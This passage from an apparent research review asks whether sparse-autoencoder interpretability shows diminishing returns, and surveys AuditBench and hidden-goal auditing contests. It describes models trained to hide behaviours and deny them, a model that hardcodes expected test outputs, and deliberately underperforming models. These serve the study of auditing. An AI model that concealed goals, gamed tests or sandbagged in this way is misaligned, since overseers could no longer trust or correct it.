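For continuous features, they suppose that the error falls as *n*^(−β), and that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)). When β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

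*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only about five times as many features. A single continuous feature can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and all the others were on-or-off. A dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features, and the other 97 million entries subdivided the continuous feature.

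Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real sparse autoencoders do this, and their experiments give good reason for doubt. The subdivision appeared when every point was the same distance from the centre, as on a hollow sphere. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could vary in strength, adding dictionary entries stopped helping after roughly two per dimension. They think the varying case is more realistic.

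Heavy subdivision should also leave many entries pointing in almost the same direction. Few entries did so in the Gemma dictionaries examined. Some had 10 to 100 entries with a near-duplicate, but in the one dictionary checked closely, all of those duplicates were dead. A network trained on images had many more near-duplicates, which might be simple copies.

Dead entries and feature splitting already make the number of entries a poor measure of return, and under this model it is even less reliable. Researchers could test the model by grouping entries that cover the same continuous feature and counting the groups. If the number of entries rises tenfold but the number of groups barely changes, the larger catalogue covers almost no new features, regardless of how the error changes.

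### Predicting new cases

The obvious test of an explanation is whether it predicts data that weren't used to write it. For a dictionary entry, researchers can check whether its description predicts which new texts will activate it. If descriptions stopped improving while researchers kept adding data or computing, that would be a sign of diminishing returns.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured the returns to one kind of effort, training on more data. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on three language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. The feature descriptions did not become steadily more accurate with more data, and in several configurations the autoencoders trained on less data scored higher.

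The content of the data made more difference. Selecting activations as different from one another as possible produced more accurate descriptions than selecting them at random in 79 percent of comparisons, although the reconstructions got worse. Studies of height likewise gained more from adding people of other ancestries than from adding more Europeans.

Other measures of the same dictionaries gave different results. Reconstruction came close to its final level with a small fraction of the data. But in one configuration for Gemma 2, only 2 percent of the entries learned from 5 million fragments closely matched an entry in the 500-million-fragment dictionary, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million. This improvement is important because separate training runs often produce different entries, and reconstruction error alone would not have shown it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude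 that the right amount of data depends on what researchers want the dictionary for.

An explanation that is too broad can still get a high accuracy score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" scores high under a common method. Suppose "stop" appears 100 times in the new text and the feature is active on 20 of them. The explanation catches all 20 but wrongly predicts activity on the other 80. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific, so a steady score could hide a decline.

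They also ran a stricter test on GPT-2, in which they replaced each entry's activations with the predictions of a simple rule and measured how much worse the model became. Larger dictionaries with fewer active entries did better, which is evidence against diminishing returns over the range they tested. But their rules could describe only short patterns of words, so the result may not apply to entries for more abstract concepts.

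Neither experiment tests whether researchers can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, which is what most people want from an explanation. Researchers did this with the bracket circuit when they used it to correctly predict mistakes on long lists. A useful series would record many such predictions in advance, along with the hours and computing each one took and whether it came true. If later predictions took more work and failed more often, that would show diminishing returns that could not be attributed to a reconstruction score.

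### Whether simpler methods do as well

An explanation can be accurate and still add nothing to what simpler methods provide, and whether it seems to add anything depends heavily on which method it is compared with. Gao and colleagues tested whether single dictionary entries could do 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. The best entry generally beat the best single value in the raw activations. That is a weak baseline, because a linear probe can use all of those values at once.

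Nanda's team expected classifiers built from a few entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The team also found sparse autoencoders disappointing for removing knowledge from a model, and it put less effort into them as a result. Nanda argues that dictionaries help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but in these tasks the team already knew.

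Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested that situation directly in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They then trained the models not to confess. In each attempt, an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With each set of tools, it made 16 attempts per model, or 896 in total.

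| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. The investigator gained nothing from them without the second AI, which suggests it mostly needed more varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders and a method that reads a likely next word from a middle layer helped little on any type of model.

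The averages hide some successes. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one such model, the investigator discovered the scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features for AI governance. That was a real gain, but two of the prompting tools each succeeded 15 times. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded 14 times.

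Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the investigator identify this behaviour. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

For now, this comparison favours simple methods, at least for investigators of this kind, but it doesn't show that simple methods will always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which investigators who could only observe and prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. A model that was very good at hiding its behaviour would also leave fewer clues in its answers. If internal methods improved for several years without closing the gap on such models, that would be evidence of diminishing returns.

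### When more detail stops helping investigators

People can also have more internal detail than they can use. In the original hidden-goal contest, which Marks and colleagues held in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Nanda's team counts the contest among the cases in which sparse autoencoders were useful. It showed that investigators could succeed on a demanding case, but people can take part only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show how success changes with the amount of detail.

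With an AI investigator, researchers can repeat the contest as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model not to confess it. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. With the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models taught with documents, but made almost no difference on those taught with conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on both types.

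On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The tools included some that don't look inside the model, so the result applies to auditing in general as much as to interpretability.

Some of the failures had little to do with missing information. One model solved impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its limited time investigating them.

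Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A tool can do well when researchers check whether its output contains the right clue, yet not help an investigator who has to recognise the clue and decide what to do next. They think the gap may narrow as AI investigators become more capable. If it does, the same dictionary could become more useful without being improved.

*AuditBench* compares tools rather than amounts of detail, so it measures diminishing returns only indirectly. A direct test would give equally capable investigators 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled features from the same model, with the same time limit. Another group would receive mislabelled features. If success levelled off at 100 features, further cataloguing would have little value for this purpose. If a stronger investigator then did better with 10,000, the limit would have been the original investigators'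 ability to use the catalogue.

### Telling a limit from other causes of a flat curve

Results can also flatten because researchers have moved on. If 100 researchers confirm 20 explanations in one year and 50 researchers confirm 10 the next, the field's output has halved but the output per researcher hasn't changed. This is a realistic concern for sparse autoencoders, since a prominent team deliberately reduced its work on them. Researchers who publish such curves should report hours and computing along with results, including work done by AI systems. Otherwise, human productivity could seem to rise even though each explanation took as much total work as before.

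The measure may also be flawed. When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, the reconstruction scored 98.2 percent on a common scale, where the unaltered model scores 100 percent and the model with that layer's activations erased scores zero. Erasing the layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. If a model's normal prediction error is 2.0 and erasing the layer raises it to 12.0, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2 percent.

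The same researchers also found that GPT-4, with the reconstruction in place, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing used to train GPT-4. By this measure there is still a great deal of room for improvement, even though the first measure is already near its limit.

Even a perfect reconstruction could be worthless as an explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations and use one at a time. Its reconstructions would be exact but would reveal no structure.

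Very strict measures have the opposite problem, since every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao describes. As researchers adopt harder tests, they have to keep running the easier ones to compare results from different years. Barez and colleagues propose a common five-dimension framework for evaluating interpretability results, which could make such comparisons easier if researchers adopted it.

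The floor may also exist because researchers chose the wrong kind of part. If it comes from describing curved surfaces with straight directions, a method that represents a circle by its angle could go below it with far fewer entries. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on the same model with a different kind of part, such as groups of entries, neurons or sparse pieces of the weights. If the floor disappeared, it would have been a limit of sparse autoencoders. If several kinds of part left about the same share of the model's behaviour unexplained, the limit would more likely be in the model itself.

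The case for a real limit would be strong if returns levelled off on several graded tests and for several kinds of component, after accounting for research effort. The evidence so far mostly concerns one kind of component and one measure, reconstruction. Even for reconstruction, nobody has trained large enough dictionaries at enough layers to say with confidence where the error stops falling.
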